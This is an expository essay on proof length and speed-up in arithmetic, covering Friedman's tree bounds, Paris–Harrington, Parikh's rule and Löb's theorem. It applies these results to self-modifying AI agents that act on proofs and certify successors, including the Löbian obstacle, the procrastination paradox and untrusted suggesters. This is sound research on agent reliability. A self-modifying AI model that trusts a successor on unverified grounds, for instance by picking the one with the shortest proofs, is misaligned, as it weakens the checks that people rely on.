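The 2006 figures cover unlabelled trees with i + 10 vertices, which this argument does not. Any n that works for i + 10 also works for the stricter limit i + 4. A few extra lines therefore turn a PA proof for i + 10 into one for i + 4, so the proof for i + 10 must have nearly A(10) symbols. Since Boolos's f(4, 4) is a stack of 65,536 twos, A(10) is far larger than a stack of 1,000. If Friedman's unproved figure is right, the popular claim about PA is therefore a large understatement.

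Friedman (2006), in *Sigma01/optimal/size*, reduces the six labels to three with the same bound. TREE[3] is the length of the longest sequence without an embedding for three labels. A week after the first clarification, Friedman (2006), in a second message, *Clarification of Smith Article*, estimated that about a trillion symbols are enough to prove that TREE[3] exists if the extra induction covers all formulas. A proof in ATR that TREE[3] exists needs more symbols than the running time of any program that ACA_0 + Π^1_2-BI can prove to halt with a proof of at most 2^2^⋯^2 symbols, where the tower contains 1,000 twos.

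### The Paris–Harrington principle

Ramsey's theorem also has a finite version that PA cannot prove. Call a non-empty set of natural numbers large if it has at least as many members as its smallest member. For example, {3, 7, 20} is large and {5, 6, 7} is not. In 1977 Jeff Paris and Leo Harrington considered this principle:

For all k, m and n there is an N such that, however one colours the n-element subsets of {0, …, N−1} with k colours, there is a large set of at least m of these numbers whose n-element subsets all have the same colour.

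Without the word "large", this is the ordinary finite Ramsey theorem, which PA proves. With it, N grows too fast for PA.

The fast-growing hierarchy measures such growth. It starts with F_0(x) = x + 1, and each next function applies the previous one x + 1 times, starting from x. This gives F_1(x) = 2x + 1 and F_2(x) = (x + 1)·2^(x+1) − 1, and F_3(2) has over 121 million digits. The hierarchy continues through infinite ordinals, and at certain ordinals the input x determines which earlier function to use. F_ε0, the function at the ordinal ε_0, eventually exceeds every provably total function of PA. Giroux cites a proof by Takayuki Kihara that the longest sequence of trees with at most i + 4 vertices exceeds F_ε0(G), where G is Graham's number, a very large number from Ramsey theory. This fits Friedman's claim that PA has no feasible proof for those trees.

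Freund (2016), in *Proof Lengths for Instances of the Paris-Harrington Principle*, asks how much induction one needs to prove single instances. IΣ_n allows induction for formulas with up to n alternating blocks of quantifiers, the first of them ∃, before a mechanically checkable condition. For any fixed k and n ≥ 2, IΣ_{n−1} proves that a suitable N exists for every m. These proofs follow a natural argument, and a primitive recursive function produces them. With one level less, the situation changes:

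- For all sufficiently large n, no proof in IΣ_{n−2} of the instance with 10^(35(n−2)²) colours and m = n + 1 has a Gödel number of F_ε0(n−3) or less.
- With only eight colours, the same holds for IΣ_{n−3} and F_ε0(n−4). Freund left open whether eight colours are enough for the stronger fragment IΣ_{n−2}.

For 20-element subsets, the natural proof is in IΣ_19, and the first bound applies to proofs in IΣ_18 if 20 is large enough. The bounds still hold under any primitive recursive change in how proofs are coded, so they also hold for the number of symbols when n is large.

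### How a short proof yields a fast-growing function

Freund's method is easiest to follow for a fixed fragment IΣ_j. PA proves that whenever IΣ_j proves a sentence of the form "there is an N with this checkable property", the sentence is true. This is a reflection principle, and it turns proofs into numbers:

1. By reflection, PA proves that for every p and n there is an N such that, if p encodes an IΣ_j proof of the n-th instance, N makes that instance true.
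2. A program can search for such an N, so there is a provably total function g(p, n) of PA that returns one. We can assume that g never decreases in either argument.
3. Let f be any provably total function of PA with f(n) ≥ n. If the n-th instance had a proof with code p ≤ f(n), the smallest suitable N would be at most g(f(n), f(n)).
4. That expression is also a provably total function of n. The smallest N for n colours and n-element subsets eventually exceeds all such functions, so for large n there is no such proof.

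The code of the shortest proof in IΣ_j therefore eventually exceeds every provably total function of PA.

The main theorem is harder because the fragment changes with n, and PA does not prove reflection for all fragments at once. Freund therefore uses "slow proofs", from work on slow consistency. A slow proof is a pair consisting of an ordinary proof in IΣ_{n+1} and the number F_ε0(n), so a proof that uses more complex induction has a much larger code. Reflection for slow proofs is weak enough that every function g that is provably total in PA plus this principle satisfies g(F_ε0(n−1)) ≤ F_ε0(n) for large n. The four steps then work for all fragments together.

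Freund argues that the result also excludes natural proofs in IΣ_{n−2}. If one intelligible idea produced all the proofs, elementary reasoning should be able to show that the idea works, so the length of the proofs could not grow faster than elementary reasoning can handle. This is plausible, but it depends on an informal idea of naturalness, and Freund knows no formal condition that guarantees a natural sequence of proofs. The theorem also holds only for "sufficiently large" n, with no threshold specified, so it might apply only to instances too large to matter in practice. Smith's bound applies to one specific sentence, but its exact value depends more on how one formalises proofs.

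The instances need these long proofs only in theories that limit induction. Full PA can use more induction as n increases, so the lengths of its proofs are bounded by a primitive recursive function of n, although PA does not prove the general principle.

The same four steps apply to Goodstein sequences. A Goodstein sequence starts with a number written as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written in the same way. Replacing every 2 with 3 and subtracting 1 gives the next term, replacing every 3 with 4 and subtracting 1 gives the one after that, and so on. The sequence from 3 is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0, while the sequence from 4 takes about F_3(2) steps to reach 0. Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that every such sequence reaches 0, and Laurence Kirby and Paris showed in 1982 that PA cannot prove this. The number of steps from n eventually exceeds every provably total function of PA, so by Freund's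 argument, the proofs in any fixed fragment IΣ_j that the sequence from n reaches 0 grow just as fast.

### Famous theorems and open problems

No comparable lower bound is known for a famous open problem in a strong theory. Pudlak names two results that would justify the whole subject. One is a proof that the four colour theorem, whose known proofs are very long, has no short proof in ZF, and the other is the same result for P ≠ NP. In 1998 he called proving such results "a very distant goal", because the known lower bounds were for artificial statements or very weak proof systems.

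The methods behind the tree and colouring results offer little help. They require a statement that some number exists and a reason why that number must be enormous. The four colour theorem states that every map of a certain kind has a colouring, and a program can check each map within a known time, so there is no enormous number to use. P ≠ NP implies that each proposed fast algorithm fails on some input. But the method would require the smallest such input to grow faster than functions that ZF proves total, and nobody has shown anything like that.

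Even a successful bound would apply only to the theory in question. Pudlak warns that a bound for ZF might disappear after adding Con_ZF, and Friedman's figures are a concrete parallel. For trees with at most i + 4 vertices, a proof in PA needs at least A(10) symbols, but a proof that can also use the axioms of ACA needs at most 10,000.

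## Accepting a proof that a proof exists

One can also shorten a proof without stronger axioms by proving in T the sentence Pr_T(φ), which states that T has a proof of φ, instead of proving φ. For some sentences φ, this proof is short even though every proof of φ in T is enormous.

One example is the sentence G, which states that PA has no proof of G shorter than a googolplex symbols. PA has a fairly short proof that G is provable. If G is false, then PA has a proof of G with fewer than a googolplex symbols. If G is true, then checking every text below that length confirms it, and the record of the check is a proof of G in PA. The short proof describes this long check but doesn't carry it out.

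### The theorem for finite consistency statements

Pudlak proves a general theorem of this kind. Let T be a sufficiently strong theory, and let f be an increasing, provably total function of T whose values have short verifications in T. As before, every proof of Con_T(f(n)) in T has at least f(n)^δ symbols, for some fixed δ > 0, but T has a proof of Pr_T(Con_T(f(n))) of length on the order of log n. This proof is as short as the proof of Con_T(f(n)) in T + Con_T and needs no new axiom.

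The short proof formalises this argument in T:

1. If T is inconsistent, it proves every sentence, so it proves Con_T(y) for every number y.
2. If T is consistent, no text with y or fewer symbols is a proof of a contradiction. Checking these texts one at a time gives a proof of Con_T(y) in T.
3. T therefore proves Con_T(y) for every y. Since f has a value for every input, and T can verify that value by calculation, T proves Con_T(f(x)) for every x.
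4. Substituting the numeral for n gives Pr_T(Con_T(f(n))).

Only the last step depends on n, and it adds a few copies of a numeral with about log n digits. So T proves "for every y, T proves Con_T(y)", but it does not prove "for every y, Con_T(y)", which is Con_T.

The speed-up exceeds every function g that T proves total. For large n, the proof of Pr_T(Con_T(f(n))) has fewer than n symbols. If f grows at least as fast as 2^(g(n)+n), then f(n)^δ eventually exceeds g(n) for every δ > 0.

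The short proof is not evidence that T is consistent, because the argument also covers an inconsistent T, which would prove Con_T(f(n)) even if Con_T(f(n)) were false. Learning that T proves Pr_T(Con_T(f(n))) therefore gives someone a reason to believe Con_T(f(n)) only if they already trust T.

### Parikh's rule

Parikh discovered this effect in 1971, in *Existence and feasibility in arithmetic*. The article opens with a passage in which Paul Bernays asks what it means to claim that 67^(257^729) has a decimal numeral, since nobody could write it out. One can ask the same about a proof with a googolplex symbols.

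Parikh also considered what happens if a theory may treat such a proof as good enough. Henk (2016), in *Nonstandard Provability for Peano Arithmetic*, calls the resulting rule of inference Parikh's rule:

From Pr_T(φ), infer φ.

With this rule, PA gets a short proof of G by adding one line to the proof that G is provable.

If T is sound, the rule adds no theorems. When a proof first uses the rule, the premise Pr_T(φ) is already a theorem of T, so it is true, which means that T has an ordinary proof of φ. We can replace that use of the rule with the ordinary proof, then do the same for each later use. Visser and Zoethout (2018), in *Provability Logic and the Completeness Principle*, point out that T does not have to be fully sound, as long as it proves no false sentence of the form "there is a number with this mechanically checkable property". This is enough because Pr_T(φ) has that form.

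Adding Parikh's rule to a consistent theory can make it inconsistent. Let T be PA + ¬Con_PA, which is consistent if PA is. T proves that PA has a proof of 0 = 1. Because T contains all the axioms of PA, it also proves that T has such a proof. Parikh's rule then gives 0 = 1.

Parikh's theorem also covers repeated claims of provability, such as "PA proves that PA proves that φ". In Henk's statement, for every i ≥ 1 and every provably total function g of PA, there is a sentence φ such that putting i copies of "PA proves that" in front of it gives a sentence with a PA proof of some length n. With fewer than i copies, every PA proof is longer than g(n). Buss mentions only primitive recursive functions g, which gives a weaker theorem.

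For i = 2, a variant of G shows how this works. Let H be this sentence:

PA has no proof shorter than a googolplex symbols of this sentence, or of the statement that PA proves this sentence.

H is true, because if it were false, PA would have a short proof of H or of Pr_PA(H), and since PA is sound, H would be true in either case. So neither H nor Pr_PA(H) has a short proof. But PA has a short proof of Pr_PA(Pr_PA(H)). If H is true, a finite check proves it, and PA can also prove that H is provable. If H is false, PA has a proof of H or of Pr_PA(H), and either one leads to a proof of Pr_PA(H). Applying Parikh's rule twice to Pr_PA(Pr_PA(H)) then gives H.

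A proof may use the rule at any point, but anything provable with the rule has a proof that uses it only at the end. By a lemma of Per Lindström's, PA with the rule proves φ exactly when PA without it proves φ preceded by some finite number of repetitions of "PA proves that". Henk gives this lemma in a form that is provable even in a weak arithmetic.

### Why the speed-up has a computable bound

The rule adds no theorems to a sound T, so searching for ordinary proofs gives a computable bound on the speed-up, as it does for conservative extensions.

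T cannot prove that this search always ends. If it could, the bound would be a provably total function of T, and the speed-up exceeds all of those. For PA, second-order arithmetic (Z_1) can prove that the search ends, because it proves that all theorems of PA are true. The speed-up from adding Parikh's rule to PA is therefore at most a provably total function of Z_1, but adding any axiom that PA does not prove gives speed-up by every computable function.

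### The reflection scheme and Löb's theorem

One might expect the same result from adding an axiom for each sentence φ:

If Pr_T(φ), then φ.

These axioms form the local reflection scheme. Unlike the rule, the scheme adds theorems to every consistent T that contains enough arithmetic. When φ is 0 = 1, the axiom states that if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1. Since 0 ≠ 1, it follows that T does not prove 0 = 1, which is Con_T.

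The rule cannot give this result because it applies only after a proof has established Pr_T(φ). The scheme also applies when Pr_T(φ) is only assumed, so one can conclude from the falsity of φ that T does not prove φ. Parikh's rule alone yields such a conclusion only if T already proves it.

Martin Löb showed in 1955 how little of the scheme T can prove for itself. Löb's theorem applies to any T with enough arithmetic for the second incompleteness theorem:

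If T proves "if Pr_T(φ), then φ", then T proves φ.

The second incompleteness theorem gives a short proof:

1. Suppose T proves "if Pr_T(φ), then φ". Then T + ¬φ proves that T does not prove φ.
2. If T + ¬φ were inconsistent, T would prove φ. This is a simple fact about proofs, which T + ¬φ can establish. Together with step 1, it lets T + ¬φ prove its own consistency.
3. By the second incompleteness theorem, T + ¬φ is therefore inconsistent, so T proves φ.

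So if T proved the whole scheme, it would prove every sentence, including 0 = 1. A consistent T proves the axiom for φ only when it already proves φ, which makes the axiom trivial.

Löb was answering Leon Henkin's question about the sentence "T proves this sentence", which seems as if it could be either true or false. By construction, T proves that the sentence is equivalent to its own provability, so T proves the reflection axiom for it. By Löb's theorem, T then proves the sentence, so it is true.

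Löb's theorem also explains why a sound T cannot prove that Parikh's rule is safe, even in the limited sense that the rule never makes a consistent theory inconsistent. Visser and Zoethout give the argument for a weak base theory, and it works for T too. Suppose T proved that if the rule leads to 0 = 1, then T proves 0 = 1 without the rule. The rule leads to 0 = 1 if T proves Pr_T(0 = 1). So T would prove "if T proves Pr_T(0 = 1), then Pr_T(0 = 1)", which is the reflection axiom for the sentence Pr_T(0 = 1). By Löb's theorem, T would then prove Pr_T(0 = 1), which is impossible because that sentence is false and T is sound.

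As far as PA can prove, then, it might resemble PA + ¬Con_PA, which is consistent but proves false statements about what it can prove. Henk concludes from work by Lev Beklemishev that a weak arithmetic proves that PA with Parikh's rule is consistent if and only if PA with the reflection scheme is consistent. Although the first system has exactly the theorems of PA and the second has more, proving the first consistent is as hard as proving the second consistent, because it requires knowing that PA's theorems about provability do not lead to a contradiction.

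### Very large powers of two

The examples so far concern sentences about proofs. In 1993, Petr Hájek, Franco Montagna and Pudlák found an example whose sentence only states that a number exists. It uses a weak theory called IΔ_0 + Ω_1. Parikh's 1971 article introduced IΔ_0, which restricts PA's induction to formulas whose quantifiers all have explicit upper bounds. According to Buss, Parikh showed that IΔ_0 cannot prove that exponentiation always has a value. The axiom Ω_1 states that x^(log y) exists for all x and y, which is much weaker than the claim that 2^x exists for every x.

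Let N be 2_n, the value of a stack of n twos, and consider the sentence stating that a stack of N twos has a value. Pudlak reports that IΔ_0 + Ω_1 can prove, using a number of symbols polynomial in n, that this sentence is provable. A proof of the sentence itself needs at least a constant times N symbols. For n = 5, N is 2^65,536.

Pudlak gives no proof, but the construction of cuts that Solovay used for GB explains why the difference is so large. With it, the theory can prove, in a number of symbols polynomial in m, that a stack of m twos has a value. It can also prove the general statement that such a proof exists, provided that m and a few exponentials of m exist. When m is N, this requires only that a stack of slightly more than n twos has a value, which can be proved in a number of symbols polynomial in n. The short proof therefore only has to establish that there are numbers large enough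 to encode a text whose length is polynomial in N, not that a stack of N twos has a value.

This example gives a larger speed-up than the theorem about Con_T(f(n)), which gives a speed-up only by provably total functions of T. In IΔ_0 + Ω_1, those functions all grow more slowly than 2^x, while the speed-up here exceeds any fixed number of nested exponentials.

### Stronger notions of provability

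Parikh's rule adds no theorems to a sound theory, even when used repeatedly. The reflection scheme can keep adding them. After adding the scheme for PA, one can add the scheme for the enlarged theory, and so on through infinite ordinals. A stronger version of the scheme also covers formulas with a variable. For each formula A(x), it states that for every number n, if the theory proves A(n), then A(n) is true. Solomon Feferman showed that every true sentence of arithmetic has a proof in some iteration of this stronger scheme over PA. *Iterating reflection over intuitionistic arithmetic* (2024) traces that result to a theorem of Joseph Shoenfield's about an infinite rule of inference. Feferman's result does not provide a method for finding all arithmetical truths, because no program can tell which descriptions of an iteration are legitimate.

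*Axiomatizing provable n-provability* (Kolmakov and Beklemishev, 2018) connects iterated reflection with a broader version of accepting a proof that a proof exists. A sentence is 1-provable in S if it follows from the axioms of S together with all true Π1 sentences. A program can list the sentences that PA proves to be 1-provable, but it can't list all the sentences that are 1-provable in PA, because that would require identifying all the true Π1 sentences.

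Accepting all of those sentences does add theorems. For example, PA proves that Con_PA is 1-provable. If PA is inconsistent, it proves everything, including Con_PA. If PA is consistent, then Con_PA is a true Π1 sentence, so it is one of the extra axioms. The same argument works for every axiom "if Pr_PA(φ), then φ" of the reflection scheme. Either PA proves φ, and the axiom follows from φ, or "PA does not prove φ" is a true Π1 sentence, and the axiom follows from that.

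Kolmakov and Beklemishev determined exactly how much one gains. The sentences that PA proves to be 1-provable in PA are the theorems of the theory obtained by iterating the local reflection scheme over PA ε_0 times, where ε_0 is the limit of the ordinals ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on. For elementary arithmetic (EA), a weak theory with the function 2^x, the corresponding sentences are exactly the theorems of EA with its local reflection scheme added once.

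The two descriptions give the same theorems, but the proofs differ greatly in length. Kolmakov and Beklemishev construct sentences φ_n for which EA has a proof of "φ_n is 1-provable in EA" whose length is polynomial in n. Proving φ_n from the reflection scheme instead takes a longer proof, and no fixed number of nested exponentials bounds the increase. The φ_n are again finite consistency statements, covering proofs of length up to 2_n, for the theory obtained from EA by adding the statement that EA is consistent, then the statement that the resulting theory is consistent, and so on for every finite number of steps.

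This speed-up is much smaller than the one Parikh's rule gives over PA. If we add to EA an axiom stating that every stack of twos has a value, the resulting theory proves that the two descriptions of the theorems agree. The increase in length is therefore bounded by applying the function 2_n some fixed number of times.

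## What a reasoner with a limited budget gains from trusting a stronger one

Researchers study self-modifying agents, whose decisions could change if they had shorter proofs. Such an agent is a program that makes observations, chooses actions, and may rewrite its own code or build another agent. The program that acts afterwards is its successor. Suppose the agent reasons in a theory T and can handle proofs of at most N symbols. A successor that reasons in a stronger theory S may have short proofs of sentences whose shortest proofs in T exceed N symbols. The agent can use those proofs only if it relies on S, and T generally cannot prove that S is reliable.

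### An agent that acts only on proofs

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes a simple agent of this kind. The agent has a fallback policy, which gives a default action for each observation, such as doing nothing, and a suggester, a capable component that nobody fully trusts. The suggester proposes an action together with a formal proof in T that the action's expected utility (its average payoff, weighted by probability) is at least that of the default. The agent checks the proof and takes the proposed action if the proof is correct, or the default if it isn't. Anyone who believes the theorems of T can conclude that the agent does at least as well as its fallback policy, however unreliable the suggester is.

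Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff had studied similar agents in a 2013 draft. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the post that announced it, explains why they used proof as the standard. If each of 1,000 modifications had an independent 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be about 63%. Proofs add no separate risk at each step, because every theorem is true if the axioms are. The post concedes that first-order logic is a poor way to represent most real environments, but the inside of a computer chip, where an agent would rewrite its code, is highly predictable.

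### A budget of 10^15 symbols

Let T be PA, let S be PA + Con_PA, and let N be 10^15 symbols, or about a petabyte of text. Let 2_6 be an exponential tower of six twos. The default action has utility 1/2. Another action, a, has utility 1 if PA has no proof of a contradiction in 2_6 symbols or fewer, and utility 0 otherwise. The claim that a is at least as good as the default is then equivalent to Con_PA(2_6), and PA has a short proof of this equivalence.

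The lower bound for finite consistency statements implies that every PA proof of Con_PA(2_6) is too long for anyone to write down, so an agent that demands a proof in PA has to take the default. S has Con_PA as an axiom, and applying it to the number 2_6 gives a proof in S. If that proof takes a million symbols, nearly all of them for coding proofs as numbers, an agent that accepts S can check it, take action a and double its payoff.

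No machine could search through texts of 2_6 symbols, so a smaller bound is more realistic. Con_T(10^15) states that no proof of a contradiction in T fits within the agent's budget. If T is finitely axiomatised and sequential, and its logic includes Rosser's C-rule, then by Pudlák's bounds the shortest proof of this statement in T has between about 4 × 10^11 and 10^15 symbols, ignoring constants. In T + Con_T, the proof would again take about a million symbols.

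The example is derived from the theorems on finite consistency. Fallenstein and Soares do not discuss proof length, and neither does *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), which studies agents that maximise expected utility without requiring proofs. The post about the 2013 draft lists how to treat agents with bounded resources as an unsolved problem.

### Three policies

The agent could demand a proof in T, accept the axioms of S, or accept its successor's report that S proves the sentence.

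| Policy | What the agent checks | What it relies on | Action in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| demand a proof in T | a proof in T, if one fits the budget | T | the default |
| accept the axioms of S | the proof in S | S | a |
| accept the successor's report | the successor's program | S, and the successor reporting only theorems of S | a |

An agent that accepts S does not have to trust the successor, because the successor can hand over its proof for checking. The suggester works the same way, so a careless or hostile suggester cannot get a bad proof past the check. If the agent accepts a bare report instead, it does not have to read the proof, which matters when the proof in S is also longer than N. But the agent then has to establish that the successor's program reports only sentences that have a proof, and that the hardware runs the program correctly.

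*Naturalistic trust among AIs* describes a case where S is T itself. An AI that reasons in PA finds an automated theorem prover, carefully establishes that the prover also uses PA, and sees a useful lemma on the prover's display. The AI can conclude that PA proves the lemma, but it cannot assert the lemma without something like Parikh's rule. With that rule, a small AI could use the results of a prover with a much larger budget, including theorems whose proofs it could never read.

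*Escaping the loebian obstacle* proposes letting an agent believe, outside its formal logic L, that L is sound. The agent could then delegate proofs to subordinates with more computing power and accept the results. A reply points out that L together with this belief is a new system, L', which does not include the belief that L' is sound. The agent can trust subordinates that use L, but not those that share all of its own beliefs. This still helps an agent with a small budget, since a subordinate can do long proofs in L. But the agent has accepted a stronger theory, L', which has speed-up over L for the same reason that PA + Con_PA has speed-up over PA.

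### What different claims require of S

If S is consistent and contains Robinson arithmetic, every Π1 claim it proves is true. Suppose S proves that every number has some mechanically checkable property, but some number m lacks it. Robinson arithmetic can reproduce the calculation that shows this, so S proves that m lacks the property. S also proves that m has it, since it proves that every number does, so S is inconsistent, contrary to assumption. Con_PA(2_6) is a Π1 claim because it means that no text of 2_6 symbols or fewer is a proof of a contradiction in PA.

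A reasoner can rely on S's claims that something exists only if S proves no false sentence of the form "some number has this checkable property". Consistency does not guarantee this. If PA is consistent, so is PA + ¬Con_PA, but PA + ¬Con_PA proves that a search for a contradiction in PA will eventually succeed. An agent that accepted this theorem and waited for the result would wait forever.

That condition also covers claims of the form "for every x there is a y", such as the claim that a program halts on every input. If S proves the general claim, it proves each instance by substituting a numeral for x. Each instance claims only the existence of a suitable y, so the condition guarantees that it is true. Claims with more alternations of "every" and "some" require stronger conditions, and only a sound S is reliable for all of them.

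Many safety claims are Π1, for example that for every t, no disaster happens by time t. Fallenstein and Soares show that comparisons of expected utility can also have this form. They give future time steps weights whose sum is finite, and assume that all weights and utilities are computable fractions. Then "a is at least as good as the fallback" is equivalent to the claim that, for all times t and u, the utility from a up to time t, plus the most that later steps could add, is at least the utility from the fallback up to time u. A program can check this for any given t and u.

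The agent cannot judge S by how short its proofs are, because false axioms also shorten proofs. If it chose the successor with the shortest proofs, it would tend to choose an inconsistent one, which has a short proof of every sentence. Testing S on known results may not help either. PA + ¬Con_PA would pass every such test, because it never contradicts a theorem of PA or the result of a calculation.

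Someone who already relies on the soundness of T needs no further assumption to accept T + Con_T. If T is sound, it is consistent, so Con_T is true and T + Con_T is sound too. The consistency of T alone is not enough. If T is PA + ¬Con_PA, for example, it proves its own inconsistency, so adding Con_T produces a contradiction.

### Why agents can prove only weaker successors safe

Suppose that action a replaces the agent with a successor of the same design, which checks proofs in a theory T'. Fallenstein and Soares work out how T could prove that a is at least as good as the fallback:

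1. T proves that the expected utility of a is the average, over the successor's possible observations, of the expected utility of what the successor then does.
2. T proves that if the successor always followed its own fallback policy, the result would be at least as good as the agent's current fallback.
3. By examining the successor's code, T proves that for every observation, the successor either follows its fallback or has a proof in T' that its action is at least as good.
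4. T concludes that the successor's action really is at least as good.

The last step requires T to prove that whatever T' proves about such comparisons is true. If T' is T, Löb's theorem implies that T would then prove every such comparison, including the false ones. An agent that reasons in a sound T therefore cannot use this argument to approve even a successor identical to itself. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle.

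Assuming the missing principle anyway can lead to bad decisions. Fallenstein and Soares illustrate this with what they call the procrastination paradox. An agent wants a button pressed but does not care when. At each step, it can press the button or leave everything unchanged until the next step. It reasons that if it waits, its future self will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed later. Either way, the button gets pressed, so the agent concludes that waiting is fine. It repeats this reasoning at every step and never presses the button.

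A simple way around the obstacle is to give later agents weaker theories. Let T_0 be ZFC, and let each T_{n+1} add to T_n the principle that whatever T_n proves about numbers is true. An agent that starts with T_7 can approve a successor that uses T_6, which can approve one that uses T_5, and so on. The seventh successor uses T_0 and cannot approve another in the same way.

Proofs also get longer with each successor, because its theory is weaker. Since T_{n+1} proves the consistency of T_n, it has speed-up over T_n by every computable function. The agent that uses T_1 has a short proof of Con_{T_0}(2_6), but its successor, which uses T_0, has no proof short enough to write down. To gain from speed-up, an agent would need a successor with a stronger theory, but this method allows only weaker ones.

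Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found an infinite sequence of theories in which the n-th theory trusts the next one, provided that n does not encode a contradiction in ZF. Each theory can check this condition for its own n by calculation, but none can prove that it holds for every n. The theories are consistent, but they prove the presumably false sentence that ZF is inconsistent. By the argument about Π1 claims, an agent could still rely on them for such claims. Fallenstein later constructed an infinite sequence of sound theories, each of which trusts the next for Π1 claims. This trust does not justify the reasoning about the button, because "the button will get pressed eventually" is not a Π1 claim.

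Even in these sequences, each theory proves that the next is consistent, which the next cannot prove about itself. So each theory has speed-up over its successor by every computable function, although the sequence never ends.

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is an earlier design for a program that rewrites itself once it has proved that the rewrite is an improvement. Fallenstein and Soares argue that it has the same problem and a second one. The machine has to compare a rewrite with continuing unchanged, but it cannot rule out that its own theory is inconsistent. If the theory is inconsistent, a machine that continues might happen to approve the best possible action, so the machine cannot prove that any other action is strictly better than continuing.

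### How much a certified successor can save

If T can prove that S is consistent, then S shortens proofs of Π1 claims at most polynomially compared with T. Suppose S proves a Π1 sentence φ in L symbols. T can verify this proof in about L^k symbols, for some fixed k, and so prove that S proves φ. T can then derive φ from the consistency of S and the argument about Π1 claims. This last step adds at most a power of the length of φ, so the length of the whole proof in T is polynomial in L. The same reasoning applies to other claims whenever T has a short proof of "if S proves φ, then φ".

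An agent that demands a proof of its successor's reliability therefore gives up the larger savings on the claims that the proof covers. If k is 2 and the agent's budget is 10^15 symbols, it can verify a proof in S of up to about 30 million symbols, ignoring constants. The agent can gain more from the successor's faster hardware or better search than from the successor's axioms. To use the million-symbol proof of Con_PA(2_6), the agent has to accept Con_PA or something else that PA cannot prove.

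An agent with a limited budget may not need to prove that T is fully consistent. Suppose it wants a successor that uses the same T and proofs of at most M symbols, and needs it only for claims whose counterexamples would be short. If the successor proved a false claim, its proof and the check of a counterexample would together give a proof of a contradiction only somewhat longer than M symbols. The agent therefore needs to prove only Con_T(M'), where M' is a little larger than M, and T can prove this without proving Con_T.

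Proof length is again the problem. For the finitely axiomatised theories in Pudlák's theorem, the known proofs of Con_T(M') have up to c·M' symbols, for some constant c. If c is 10, an agent with a budget of 10^15 symbols can certify a successor with a budget of almost 10^14, that successor can certify one with almost 10^13, and so on. The budgets shrink much as the theories T_7, T_6 and T_5 get weaker. Any proof of Con_T(M') needs at least about M'/(log M')² symbols, so an agent can't certify a successor with a vastly larger budget, but this bound doesn't settle whether the budgets have to shrink.

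### Agents that act on probabilities

An agent that maximises expected utility can take action a without a proof of Con_PA(2_6). The action's expected utility equals the probability that Con_PA(2_6) is true, so the agent should prefer a to the default when that probability is above 1/2. A successor's report could raise it above 1/2 even if the agent is unsure whether S is sound.

Demski and colleagues study when such agents trust their later selves, meaning that the agents would not prefer to modify those selves. They credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, so the Löbian obstacle need not arise. Their main theorem concerns an agent that chooses each action by its expected utility under the agent's initial beliefs. Under certain assumptions, this agent never strictly prefers an action that modifies its own future choices. The assumptions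 include that payoffs depend on what the agent does and not on how it thinks, and that each modification changes at most one future choice.

Another assumption is hard to meet with limited computation. The agent must value its later choice at least as highly as if it had already worked out the best one, even if it doesn't yet know what it will choose. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. They therefore leave a realistic account of agents with limited computation to future work.

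The theorem starts from logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical sentences and improving them over time. The early probabilities can be almost anything, so an agent with little time to think might start with a badly wrong probability for Con_PA(2_6). The theorem also concerns later choices by the same decision rule, and does not establish how much the agent should believe a successor that reasons from stronger axioms.

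### Finding the short proof

The short proof of Con_PA(2_6) is easy to find because it follows a known pattern. But in general, the existence of a million-symbol proof in S does not mean that the successor can find it.

In a 1956 letter to von Neumann, Gödel discussed the problem of deciding whether a first-order formula has a proof of n symbols. If S is finitely axiomatised, the successor's problem is a case of this one, because one can make the axioms the premise of an implication. In the translation that Buss quotes, Gödel suggests choosing n so large that, if a machine finds nothing, "it makes no sense to think more about the problem".

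Gödel gave two reasons for thinking that the running time might grow only like n or n². First, the proof of undecidability seemed to give only a lower bound proportional to n. Second, such a fast machine would only reduce the work from N trials to about log N or (log N)² steps, and reductions like this already occur in other finite problems. His letter gives the example of finding out whether a number is a square modulo a prime, which can be done by using the law of quadratic reciprocity repeatedly instead of trying every candidate. Gödel also asked how hard it is to determine whether a number is prime. In 2002, Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found a method that always takes polynomial time in the number of digits.

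In *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs II*, Buss (1995) proved the lower bound that Gödel had stated for ordinary, deterministic machines. He also proved Stephen Cook's conjecture that even a nondeterministic machine, which may guess and then check its guesses, cannot solve the problem in time that grows more slowly than n/log n.

The argument again uses a sentence that refers to itself. Suppose that a machine M decides in fewer than δn steps, for a small constant δ, whether a formula has a proof with at most n symbols, and accepts the formula if it does. Let F be a formula stating that M does not accept F within δn steps. If M accepted F, then F would be provable and therefore true, so M would not have accepted it. Hence M does not accept F, and F is true. But Buss shows that if F is true, it has a proof with at most n symbols, so M should have accepted it.

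Keeping that proof short is difficult because writing out the whole tape at every step would take far too many symbols. Buss divides the tape into blocks whose length is proportional to log n, and divides the run into periods during which the machine stays within two neighbouring blocks. The proof describes the computation only at the boundaries between periods, which takes a small fraction of n symbols.

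For a proof of a million symbols, this lower bound is only about a million steps, ignoring constants, which a computer can do quickly. Buss also proved that the problem is NP-complete, even for propositional logic, so it has a polynomial-time solution if and only if P = NP. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no polynomial-time method finds short proofs in every case, though many individual proofs may still be easy to find. Counting lines instead of symbols can even make the problem undecidable. Buss (1991) showed this for one version of the sequent calculus in *The undecidability of k-provability*.

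In the 2021 talk, Buss argued informally against Gödel's optimism. His first premise was that discovering mathematical truths is inherently difficult for people and machines, even together. His second was that some of this difficulty lies in deciding whether a sentence has a proof of n symbols, where n is not excessively large. He concluded that no machine can reliably answer such questions in time proportional to n or n² with a reasonable constant. The argument depends mainly on the first premise, which generalises from the methods people have tried. The argument gives no reason to think any particular proof is hard to find.

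Accepting S therefore gives the agent a limited benefit. If the agent accepts only proofs in T, no search can give it a proof of Con_PA(2_6), because every such proof is too long to write down. Once it also accepts proofs in S, some proof fits within its budget, so it can leave the search to a successor and check the result.

### The objection that the sentences are special

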